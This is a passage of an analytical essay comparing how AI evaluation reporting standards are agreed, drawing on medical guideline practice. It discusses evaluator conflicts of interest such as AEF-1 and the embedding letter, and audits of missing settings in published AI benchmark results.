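The summary reports that labs, auditors and government institutes disagreed about some of the practices, perhaps because the same request can burden each of them in different ways.

One proposal is to register an evaluation's design before building it. The main argument for this, as with drug trials, is that testers can't pick a flattering result afterwards. But a lab that builds dozens of internal tests a month may not want competitors to know what it plans to measure, and an auditor may have signed a contract that forbids publication. A government institute studying biological weapons could reveal sensitive information just by describing the threat it is testing for.

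The candidate list offers a partial solution, because it accepts a timestamped equivalent of a public registration. For example, a tester could keep the plan private and publish only its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that is easy to compute from the full text but infeasible to reverse. If the tester later releases the plan, readers can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. A tester could still register ten plans and release only the one that worked out well, so someone would also have to count the plans each tester registers.

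Under the list's contamination item, evaluators report whether any of the test material was in the model's training data and how they checked. Usually only the developer can search that data. An outside auditor can look for indirect signs, such as a model that completes a test question from its first few words, but finding none proves little. An auditor might therefore support the practice in principle but vote against wording they could never satisfy. Changing the item to "say whether you could check, and what you found" would probably avoid this problem.

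The list also includes a request to say what decisions depend on a result, such as a score that would lead a company to hold back a model. Regulators would find this very useful, but a company might worry that lawyers will hold it to the threshold after circumstances have changed, or that it will look reckless if it releases a model that scored just below it. An academic who builds a benchmark to study reasoning may have no decision in mind.

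These are guesses about motives, and the panel's written comments would be better evidence. If the project hasn't published them, it could do so anonymously. A paragraph on each of five disputed practices, in the style of WHO's steroid panel, would add little length to the guidance.

### Consulting experts without a vote

Other projects reached agreement by less formal means. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, sets out what a developer's model report should disclose about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Like the CONSORT group, they supplied examples of good reporting, and they added a three-page template. Researchers have since scored developers' model reports against the standard.

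In a consultation, the experts comment and the authors decide. This is faster than a Delphi and tends to produce a more coherent document, since nobody has to find wording that will pass a vote. But a reader can't tell whether 22 of the 23 experts consulted on STREAM supported a requirement or only eight did, so it would be wrong to say that 23 experts approved the document.

STREAM's narrow scope is an advantage, because a group that discusses only weapons can be much more precise about what a threat model explanation should contain than a panel that discusses all AI evaluations, which has to write "explain the threat model, if relevant". Medical researchers usually get this precision by writing a general checklist first and then extending it. In AI evaluation the specialized document came first, so somebody will have to check whether it is consistent with the general ones.

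### Agreement among government institutes

On 12 February 2026 NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, published a list of points its members agree on and questions they had not settled. According to UK AISI, the members agree that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they develop or run a test, and should say so in their report. They also agree that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable.

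Few people would disagree with these statements. They may have to be this uncontroversial for ten governments or their equivalents to approve the same text, and a country that has just set up an institute can still adopt the list as a starting point. To meet the Institute of Medicine's standards for guidelines, however, the statements would need to be worded so that someone can check whether people comply. A reader can check whether a report states the purpose of a test, but would find it much harder to check whether the test is repeatable "in principle".

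The list of open questions is more informative. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) mentions two that the members planned to discuss at a summit in India the following week: how evaluation should extend beyond models to the systems built around them, and what information evaluators should share. An evaluator who reads that the governments disagree or are undecided on a question at least knows that it has no official answer yet.

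Publishing an open question discloses less than a minority report, because readers learn what the members haven't settled but not necessarily which institute takes which side. It still avoids a problem that medical panels have had, where organizers smooth over a disagreement to announce a result on time.

Some members then wrote individually about best practice. According to ISED, the post by Canada's institute on what evaluators should share is part of a series that also includes contributions from the EU's AI Office, France and Singapore. This resembles how members of a guideline committee draft different chapters, except that these drafts are public and carry their authors' names. Outsiders can therefore compare what Canada proposed with what the whole network later accepted.

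In July the network completed its first best-practice document, on the automated evaluation of language models. This coincided with a meeting in Seoul where members also discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents, according to UK AISI. The AAIMES Network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers the steps of an evaluation in order, starting with deciding what to learn and which existing tests suit that purpose. It builds on NIST's earlier guidance and adds advice for third-party evaluators, notably on capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can.

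*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, is much easier to apply than the February list. It says it covers how to record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods, and how to check detailed results for errors. An editor or a client could check, for example, whether a tester had recorded the prompts. The members went from general principles to checkable advice in about five months, which suggests that the February list was vague partly because it came early.

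The government institutes can also draw on their own experience testing models, but most of the people who will use the document are outside the network. A third-party evaluator with six employees may be unable to do what is routine for a national institute. Medical guideline groups address this problem by putting future users on the panel or asking them to review the draft. An evaluation document needs the same input before anyone concludes that its advice is practical.

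### Groups with a narrower membership

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its brief *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* sets out practices from across its member companies, but says that the field has "little scientific consensus for researchers to draw on".

Companies have a good claim to be heard because they run more evaluations than anyone else and know which proposals would be impossible a week before a release. They can also start following a practice as soon as they agree on it. But when a group consists only of the companies being tested, its members share an interest in keeping the requirements light. They may leave out a useful practice that none of them follows, because no member has a reason to propose it. A document from such a group is better evidence of what leading developers find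 acceptable than of what they ought to disclose.

AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluators, raises the corresponding question about evaluators who write rules for their own profession.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has set up a working group on biological evaluations. NTI (2026) plans to distinguish the danger of a model that lets people with little expertise do something they otherwise couldn't from the danger of one that helps already capable people do more. This distinction is useful for writing a checklist because testing for the first danger requires a comparison group of novices, while testing for the second requires one of experts. The group will also look at whether published evaluations measure the capabilities that matter.

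NTI's group will produce voluntary guidance and won't certify models. It doesn't attribute remarks to individual members, and it won't ask them for test questions, model weights or other sensitive material. These rules should make it easier for company scientists to take part. But the group will therefore have to judge some evaluations without seeing the questions, which seriously limits its ability to tell whether those tests measure what they should.

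A group can keep remarks anonymous and still publish a list of its members. Delphi organizers routinely do both, and ACCORD asks them to explain how they chose the panel. If NTI also kept the membership private, readers could not tell whether the group included any critics of the companies, or any biologists who think the danger is exaggerated. If there are security reasons to withhold a few names, the group could still publish how many members come from companies, governments, universities and elsewhere.

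### The procedures compared

Whoever publishes a document can normally revise it, so the last column of the table names the publisher.

| Document | Who took part | Votes | Published dissent | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evals-Consensus guidance | 121 people in four groups, after a public consultation | Two Delphi rounds | Splits between groups | Evals-Consensus |
| STREAM | The authors, who consulted 23 experts | None; the authors decided | No breakdown by requirement | The authors |
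| NAAIMES list and best-practice document | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | No vote count | Open questions, in the February list | The network |
| Frontier Model Forum brief | Member companies | No vote count | None | The Forum |
| NTI biology guidance (in preparation) | A working group that NTI convened | Not yet known | Remarks not attributed to members | NTI |

Evals-Consensus comes closest to the medical procedure. Its result is also the easiest to criticize, largely because there is more to examine than in the Forum's brief, which has no rule to dispute. Readers of Evals-Consensus can dispute the 50% rule or the wording of a practice. Being easier to criticize does not make the Delphi the worse process.

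The documents also aren't independent of one another. The 52 papers behind the Evals-Consensus list include STREAM, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, two documents from Britain's AI Security Institute and RAND's suggestions. If all of these projects tell evaluators to disclose their prompts, that is partly because their authors have read each other's work and in some cases probably attended the same meetings. Agreement among the documents is therefore weaker evidence for a practice than their number suggests. The agreement does make coordination easier, since an evaluator who follows one document will already have done much of what the others recommend.

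The SORT and Asilomar groups dealt with a similar overlap by merging their lists into CONSORT, but a merger would be harder for AI evaluation. The two medical groups had written the same kind of document for the same journals, whereas the AI documents range from the results of a vote among 121 people to a brief by a handful of companies. A company might accept a practice as voluntary advice from its own trade body but object to the same sentence in a document that governments have approved.

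The groups could start smaller, by publishing a table that matches each practice on the Evals-Consensus list with the corresponding advice in the other documents. Where the wording differs only slightly, they could agree on one version. Where a practice appears in only one document, they could ask whether the other groups rejected it or never considered it, since readers can seldom tell from the documents.

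## Conflicts of interest in medical panels and among AI evaluators

A panel can review the evidence properly, set its consensus threshold in advance and publish its members' objections, and still favour a company that pays some of those members. Medical researchers have been counting such ties for more than twenty years, while AI evaluators have only recently begun to write rules about their own.

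### How common the ties are in medicine

Choudhry, Stelfox and Detsky (2002), in *Relationships Between Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines and the Pharmaceutical Industry*, surveyed 192 people who had written 44 guidelines on common adult diseases. Of the 100 who replied, 87% had some tie to the drug industry, and 59% had ties to a company whose drugs their guideline considered. More than half said their guideline group had no formal process for declaring such ties. Only two of the published guidelines disclosed individual authors' financial relationships.

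Authors with many ties may have been either more or less willing to answer than others. But even if none of the 92 who didn't reply had any ties, 45% of all 192 authors would have had at least one.

Only 7% of respondents thought their own ties had influenced the recommendations, while 19% thought their co-authors' ties had. People seem to notice this bias more readily in colleagues than in themselves, so a panellist's sincere assurance of being unbiased is weak evidence.

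In *Prevalence of financial conflicts of interest among panel members producing clinical practice guidelines in Canada and United States* (2011), Neuman, Korenstein and colleagues examined 14 American and Canadian guidelines on diabetes and high cholesterol. Of the 288 panel members, 150 (52%) had a financial conflict of interest, and 12 of those 150 had not declared it. The researchers found conflicts for eight of the 73 members who had formally declared none.

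On panels for government-sponsored guidelines, 16% of members had conflicts of interest, compared with 69% on the other panels. So it was possible to form mostly unconflicted panels even in two fields where drug companies spend heavily.

### Whether ties go with favourable recommendations

Counting financial ties doesn't show whether they change anyone's advice. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) addresses that question with a systematic review of studies that compared documents by authors with and without financial conflicts. Guidelines by authors with conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favour the drug or device in question (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.69).

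If 50 of every 100 guidelines by authors without conflicts of interest recommend a drug, the best estimate is that 63 of every 100 by conflicted authors would, a ratio of 1.26. The interval runs from about 47 to 85, so the guidelines alone can't rule out that conflicts make no difference. When the reviewers added advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews, the ratio was again 1.26, with a narrower interval of 1.09 to 1.44. Together, the four kinds of document provide reasonable evidence that conflicts of interest are associated with favorable recommendations.

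The evidence that company payments cause favourable advice is weaker than the evidence that the two go together, because a company may hire a doctor as a consultant who already likes its drug. This distinction matters less when choosing a panel. If the organizers recruit mostly from a company's consultants, the panel will be unusually enthusiastic about its drug whether the payments created the enthusiasm or followed it.

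Nejstgaard and colleagues also found one study of conflicts that don't involve drug companies. Among 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening, those with a radiologist among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, though the confidence interval was very wide (0.92 to 4.77). Radiologists earn money from mammograms and have also seen many early tumours. Either could lead them to favour screening, and a count of guidelines can't separate the two influences.

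### Eli Lilly and the sepsis guideline

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign had a dispute about money before the Infectious Diseases Society of America declined to endorse its 2016 guideline. In 2001, a large trial found that 24.7% of patients with severe sepsis died within 28 days on Eli Lilly's new drug Xigris, compared with 30.8% on a placebo. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration split 10–10 on whether to approve it. The agency approved it for patients at high risk of death, but sales were disappointing.

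Eichacker, Natanson and Danner (2006) reported in *Surviving Sepsis — Practice Guidelines, Marketing Campaigns, and Eli Lilly* that Lilly hired a public relations firm and that the marketing plan included support for the Surviving Sepsis Campaign. Lilly supplied more than 90% of the campaign's early funding. The campaign's first guideline, in 2004, recommended Xigris for patients at high risk of death.

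The guideline states that companies had no input into its text and no presence at its meetings. That may well be true, and a panel with no industry money could have read the same positive trial and reached the same conclusion. But Lilly could benefit without influencing the text. Choosing to fund a campaign on a disease for which it sold a new drug would lead doctors to hear more about both, and rules on who may vote don't address this kind of influence.

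A second large trial found no benefit, with 26.4% of patients dying on Xigris and 24.2% on a placebo. Lilly withdrew the drug in 2011. By its 2012 edition, the campaign had adopted a formal conflict policy and written its guideline without industry funding.

### What disclosure does

The most common remedy for conflicts of interest is to disclose them. But the systematic review behind ACCORD found that conflicts of interest and funding were among the items consensus documents most often left out, so ACCORD includes both. Some of ACCORD's own authors worked for drug companies, and they disclosed this.

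Disclosure leaves the conflict in place, and readers must allow for it themselves, which is hard. A reader who learns that four panel members consulted for a drug's manufacturer has no way to work out how much weaker the recommendation should be.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can even backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who could see the jar better. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose that incentive than when they didn't. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. A guideline panel, where colleagues can challenge what a member says, is very different from students guessing about coins, but the result is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

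### Rules that limit who decides

Stricter rules keep people with conflicts out of the decision, or at least require that they be outnumbered. The standard on conflicts in the Institute of Medicine's 2011 report is one example. The Guidelines International Network, an association of organizations that write guidelines, published nine principles in 2015. Cochrane tightened its policy for authors of systematic reviews in 2020. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology (AHA/ACC), which write heart guidelines together, revised their procedures in 2025.

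| Body | Members with conflicts | Chair or lead authors |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine | Only a minority, and only if the panel can't do without them | No conflicts |
| Guidelines International Network | May discuss particular topics; nobody with a direct financial conflict decides on a recommendation | No conflicts, or an unconflicted co-chair leads |
| Cochrane | At most a third of authors | First and last authors have none |
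| AHA/ACC | May discuss but not vote on recommendations their ties affect | By long-standing rule, no relevant conflicts |

Limiting conflicted members to a minority of a panel can have quite different effects from barring them from voting. Suppose five of a panel's 12 members have ties to the manufacturer, and a recommendation needs a majority of the voting members. The panel meets the minority limit, but if all five vote in favor, the recommendation needs only two votes from the other seven members. If the five may speak but not vote, it needs four of those seven votes.

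The ban doesn't stop the five from persuading people, and they may be the best-known experts in the room. An unconflicted chair helps by deciding who speaks, for how long, and when to end the discussion.

All of these rules must define which ties count as current. Cochrane counts relationships from the previous three years. Without a look-back period, a consultant could end a contract on Friday and join the panel on Monday with nothing to declare. Nobody has shown that three years is better than two or four. The right length presumably depends on how long gratitude, friendships and hopes of further work last.

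Finally, someone without a stake in the outcome can pay for the work. Under the Institute's standard, funders have no role in writing the guideline, and Cochrane doesn't accept commercial sponsorship for its reviews. This addresses the problem in the Lilly case, which recusal would not have solved.

There is little evidence that any of these remedies improves recommendations. The government panels in the study by Neuman and colleagues had far fewer conflicts, but the researchers didn't test whether those panels gave better advice. The case for the rules rests mostly on common sense and public trust.

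### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve organizations that evaluate AI or do related research. Its standard, AEF-1, is titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025). SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, also contributed. Evaluators therefore helped write the rules by which they want to be judged.

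The standard covers five areas:

- whether the evaluator had enough access and resources
- conflicts of interest
- the evaluator's control over its methods and conclusions
- the disclosure of methods and results
- the protection of sensitive information

Section 2.2 sets the condition that the system provider, meaning the developer of the AI under test, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict policy, as Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* explains, and section 2.4 requires them to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A checklist at the end turns these conditions into questions that evaluators answer for each report.

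As an example of compliance, SecureBio shows developers its report before publication so they can point out confidential business information. Developers can't use this review to remove bad results, and SecureBio tells readers if a redaction materially affects its conclusions.

AEF-1 leaves evaluators a good deal of freedom about money, and four of them have made quite different choices.

| Evaluator | Money from AI developers | Other policies |
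|---|---|---|
| METR | None, though it uses large amounts of free model access | Refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies |
| SecureBio | Sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of a test | Discloses whether it took funding |
| Transluce | Permits paid evaluations, but had done none when it last updated its policy | Took 38% of its 2025 revenue from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, as unrestricted gifts |
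| Apollo Research | Generally charges a market rate | Recuses staff with a financial interest in the company |

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends fees by arguing that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in established industries. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as grants or investments from companies it expects to test. METR says independent funding lets it choose the most promising research. Both positions are defensible, but either way the evaluator depends on its funders, whether they are companies it needs to hire it again or donors it needs to keep happy.

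Transluce accepts the kind of gift that METR refuses. Anthropic employees gave 32% of its 2025 revenue, and OpenAI employees gave 6%. Transluce and METR both support AEF-1, which shows that the standard relies mainly on disclosure and leaves the choice of funders to each evaluator.

### The September letter

On 18 September 2026, after several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside them, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions for such "embedded" evaluators.

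To keep evaluators independent, frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Companies should also embed several evaluation organizations and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with company staff. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings after a time-limited redaction process and speak directly to the company's board. They need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues even if their report is unfavorable. Their access should match that of senior employees who do similar risk assessments.

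These conditions are more demanding than AEF-1 in that most of them bind the companies. This matters because an evaluator with poor access can disclose the problem but needs the company to fix it.

The letter's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and other academics who don't run evaluation businesses. They also include the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and other organizations that could gain work and influence if companies accepted the letter. Everyone signed in a personal capacity, with an affiliation printed beside the name. The letter doesn't present embedded evaluation as a complete solution. It cites AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms, though one that still needs much work.

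### The criticism of the Forum's members

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who traces links between AI companies, charities and academic research, focused on the word "independent". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he argued in November that many of the Forum's members belong to one network, in which rich investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long been concerned about dangers from AI.

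Bak-Coleman gives the example of the head of Guidelight, a Forum member, who previously advised OpenAI on policy and ran an AI program at Longview Philanthropy, a charity associated with effective altruism. A METR board member and former executive also advised Transluce when it was starting out.

The article then applies a test from METR's own conflict policy, which asks staff to write down the details of a potential conflict and consider whether, if METR published them, a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that charities with ties to them had funded the groups checking for pollution. Most people would want to know more before trusting those groups.

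The comparison works well for donors who mainly want their AI shares to rise, but less well for those who give because they fear AI, since they might prefer an alarming report. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, notes that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism. Critics can thus suspect the same organization of being too gentle with AI companies and too eager to find danger. The two biases won't neatly cancel out, because an evaluator could exaggerate the danger of AI in general while being too gentle with the company where its friends work.

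Bak-Coleman also disagrees with many of these groups about the danger of AI, dismissing predictions that it will destroy humanity as "crank claims". That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but the links it describes are documented.

People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. The result was a second article on 3 December.

### Five alleged loopholes

Bak-Coleman (2026) complains in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while medical journal editors have a conflict policy of about one page. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the editors' policy covers only conflicts, while AEF-1 also covers access, methods and redaction. The article's other general complaint is stronger. AEF-1 seems to make little use of what medicine had already learned, since nearly all of its 39 references are about AI.

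The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which counts interests from the previous 48 months.

The criticism is correct about the question, as two cases show. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". However, Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so readers could learn about the conflict even though the checklist question missed it. A former OpenAI employee also contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the completed checklist didn't mention the earlier job.

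Section 2.2 bars a company from controlling the evaluator that tests it, but doesn't mention the company's rivals. So Anthropic could in principle control an evaluator that tests OpenAI, as long as the evaluator disclosed Anthropic's shares. The AHA/ACC rules treat a tie to the maker of a competing product as relevant, and a panellist with such a tie can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

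This reading of section 2.2 also seems right. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the example shows a tie, not the control that the loophole would allow. The September letter comes closer to closing the loophole because it opposes ownership or governance of evaluators by frontier AI companies in general.

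Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical founder of an AI company who gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organization. AEF-1 deals with shares held directly by a spouse or dependant, and a sister is normally neither. Asking evaluators about their siblings, parents and business partners would be easy, though asking about everyone they know would be impractical.

An evaluator may soften a report so that the company will invite it back. AEF-1 can do little about this because the evaluators wrote it and the companies control the invitations. The letter's condition on retaliation addresses the problem more directly, but a company that chooses a different evaluator the next year can always say it had other reasons.

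Bak-Coleman's last objection is that donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR names many of its donors, which helps, but readers can't tell from a name what the donor owns. As METR describes it, its ban covers employees of frontier companies but not investors in them. An evaluator may not know what shares its donors hold, but it could ask anyone who gives more than, say, 5% of its budget to declare stakes in AI companies.

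The general duty in section 2.4 weakens several of these objections. A pending job offer is a potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, so an evaluator who hid one would break the standard even if the checklist didn't ask about it. Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific question covers it. But the research on medical panels suggests that specific questions matter. If people rarely think their own ties influence them, they may sincerely decide that last year's consulting isn't relevant.

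The Forum could fix most of this with three small additions: a three-year look-back, a question about job talks, and the word "competitor" in section 2.2. METR's reasonable-person test would work better if someone outside METR answered it. The Guidelines International Network recommends an oversight committee for this sort of judgement.

### Why conflicts are harder to avoid in AI

Organizers of a heart guideline can usually find cardiologists who take no money from the relevant company, or statisticians who take none from any company. Such independent experts are scarcer in AI. According to an argument published in Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. Many of the experts outside those companies used to work there. A rule that barred anyone with a conflict of interest in the past four years from voting could exclude a large share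 of the people who have tested an unreleased model.

Evaluators also need the company's permission, which guideline panels don't. The COMPare team could check trial reports in leading journals against public registries without asking anyone, but an evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model has to ask its developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites earlier work showing that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing that access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) likewise describes safety testing as dependent on companies' voluntary cooperation.

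For example, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 to embed assessors from four outside organizations, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and thinks the organizations are good choices. But he judges that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the access of an employee, and no evaluator could hold the company to that pledge.

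Contracts can help a little. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights before an assessment starts, so that the company can't narrow them when evaluators find something worrying. It also suggests protecting evaluators legally and rotating them, because people who return to the same company every year may become too comfortable there. Rotation requires enough qualified organizations, though, and it removes the evaluators who know the company's systems best.

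Some evaluators also share funders. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has funded both METR and AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI auditing, according to METR and The Decoder. This is not improper, but evaluators that share donors, board members and former employers are more likely to share blind spots. Condorcet's arithmetic depends on voters being independent, so three agreeing reports from such groups are weaker evidence than three from groups with nothing in common. For the same reason, the letter's call for several embedded evaluators would achieve less than it appears to.

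### Separating the payer from the evaluator

One way to loosen these ties is to change how evaluators are funded. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, because philanthropy is unpredictable and too small for the job. An evaluator paid from such a fund would not depend on the particular company it was testing.

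The proposal would have the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, start the fund. If the Forum also chose the evaluators, the companies would have collective influence instead of individual influence, and they could all prefer lenient evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money, allocating it and selecting qualified evaluators as separate problems, which seems right. A fund could take a fixed fee from each company and assign evaluators by lot from an approved list. Companies would then have no reason to favour a lenient evaluator, and evaluators would have less reason to be lenient.

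A fund wouldn't solve the problem of access, since a company could still refuse to work with the evaluator chosen by lottery. It also wouldn't change the movement of staff between companies and evaluators.

### Whether to exclude people from the labs

The best argument for keeping lab staff involved is that only they know which logs exist, how long a rerun takes, and where a developer might hide a poor result. A former OpenAI employee at METR may be unusually good at finding what OpenAI left out. If a panel on AI evaluation excluded everyone with a recent tie to a lab, it might write a checklist that no company could complete.

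This argument is a much stronger reason to let experts with conflicts of interest speak than to let them decide. A company scientist can explain to a panel why a proposed disclosure would reveal security details, and the panel can then judge the explanation. The Guidelines International Network recommends roughly this approach for conflicted experts in medicine, along with a balance of opinion among those who give advice.

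In a project like Evals-Consensus, lab staff should probably not vote on whether a practice makes evaluations more accurate, but they have to vote on a format that everyone is meant to use. The organizers could hold both votes, or at least report the result with and without panellists with ties to labs.

Suppose a panel of 50 includes 20 employees of AI developers and 30 people with no ties to them. The panel votes on whether developers should publish every test they ran, including those with unflattering results. Eight of the employees vote yes, as do 26 of the others. Overall support is 68%, below the 70% needed to pass, but support among people without ties is 87%. A reader who saw only that the proposal failed would conclude that experts doubted it.

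The 12 lab employees who voted no might be protecting their employers, or they might know that half of all internal tests are broken prototypes that give misleading results. Their written reasons would help show which. If the problem is the prototypes, the panel could limit the rule to finished tests and vote again.

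## What AI evaluation reports leave out: audits of published results

A checklist for AI evaluation is worthwhile only if current reports leave out information readers need. CONSORT's developers could cite audits of published trials, and several teams have now audited AI evaluations similarly. Some counted missing details in large databases, while others read a few reports closely.

### A hundred thousand results

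The largest count comes from *Evaluation Cards*. As of 4 June 2026, its database held 101,955 results (101,843 in the abstract) from 30 organizations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The researchers drew these from a shared repository, Every Eval Ever, rather than by reading reports. The repository contains converted logs from common testing software, copies of leaderboards and contributions from outsiders.

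One audit of published results covered 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For each one, it checked whether the record included the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. For tests of AI agents, it also checked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. At least one of these details was missing in 96.5% of cases, and every agent result lacked both the plan and the limits. The check was lenient, since a result could pass even if its record left out the prompt.

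For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and a third party. On average, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the third parties' records contained 16.6% of them.

The researchers argue that these gaps belong to the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. They would, but the sources can omit settings that developers disclosed elsewhere. If a developer gave the temperature on page 90 of a PDF and a leaderboard copied only the score, the database would show the temperature as missing. So 96.5% is a good estimate of how often someone who relies on these databases will lack a setting, but it probably overstates how often evaluators never disclosed it. Third parties may also look better partly because their testing software logs settings automatically.

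The documentation figure needs even more care. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information on the researchers' 28-field list, or about three fields. But most of the fields come from summaries that an AI model writes from a benchmark's papers and web pages, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had such a summary. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a summary scored 93% and the rest 11%. Nobody had generated a summary for the median benchmark, which mostly explains its low score, and its creators may have documented it well.

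### When two organizations test the same model

In the database, 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party, so most published scores can't be checked there against another party's result.

*Evaluation Cards* reports that scores from different parties differed by more than its 5% threshold in 7.2% of the pairs with more than one reporter, and in 51.9% (94 of 181) of the cases in which several organizations had scores on the same metric. The second figure is the better guide to how often comparable scores disagree. The first is probably so low because most of the pairs had no scores that the researchers could compare directly.

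Reported scores for the same model on the same test sometimes differ widely. Three organizations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%.

The second example may not be a real disagreement, because Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes and the two groups may have tested different ones. The researchers used software to match names, and when they checked samples of 200, it had identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. Mistakes like these can create an apparent disagreement between scores that aren't comparable, or hide a real one. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, which matters on a test with few questions.

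### Reading the reports by hand

A person who reads the original documents can find details that a database misses. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) did this in *EvalCards*, a separate project despite the name. They tried to fill in a one-page summary for each of three models from its public documentation. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not establish the metric or the prompting method for any of 13 benchmark scores. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, they found the metric for five of 11 scores. The documentation for OLMo 2, an open model, contained more, but they often had to look up the metric in other papers, and the model's safety score was a single average over six datasets. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that copying did not cause all the gaps in the big database.

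How poor the reporting appears also depends on what auditors count. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found that more than 90% covered evaluation metrics. But a card can cover metrics and still leave out everything else a reader would need to repeat the test.

The closest reading so far is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025). They compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk. For most of the tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately against a written rubric, and then all three settled disagreements. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment. If a company withheld something for security reasons, they accepted a third party's assurance in its place.

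| Report | STREAM criteria at least partly met | Examples of what it included | Examples of what it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | Human experts' scores on a virology test; a clear account of how OpenAI had modified a different test | Confidence intervals for the virology test |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Human experts' scores on the virology test; a threshold for each benchmark | Confidence intervals for the virology test; a sample question from a private 33-question test on bioweapons |
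| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Confidence intervals for the virology test | Human experts' scores |

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were each partly met by at least one of the three reports, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. No report met the other seven. None of the reports gave a sample question, a full account of how testers tried to get the best performance from the model, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion about risk.

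Google's omission shows how much a missing comparison can matter. Its report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had answered a harder version, which flatters the model.)

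All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they chose companies that already disclosed more than most. The companies also couldn't have followed STREAM, which came out later that summer. The comparison is therefore most useful as a baseline for judging later reports.

### Model reports in 2026

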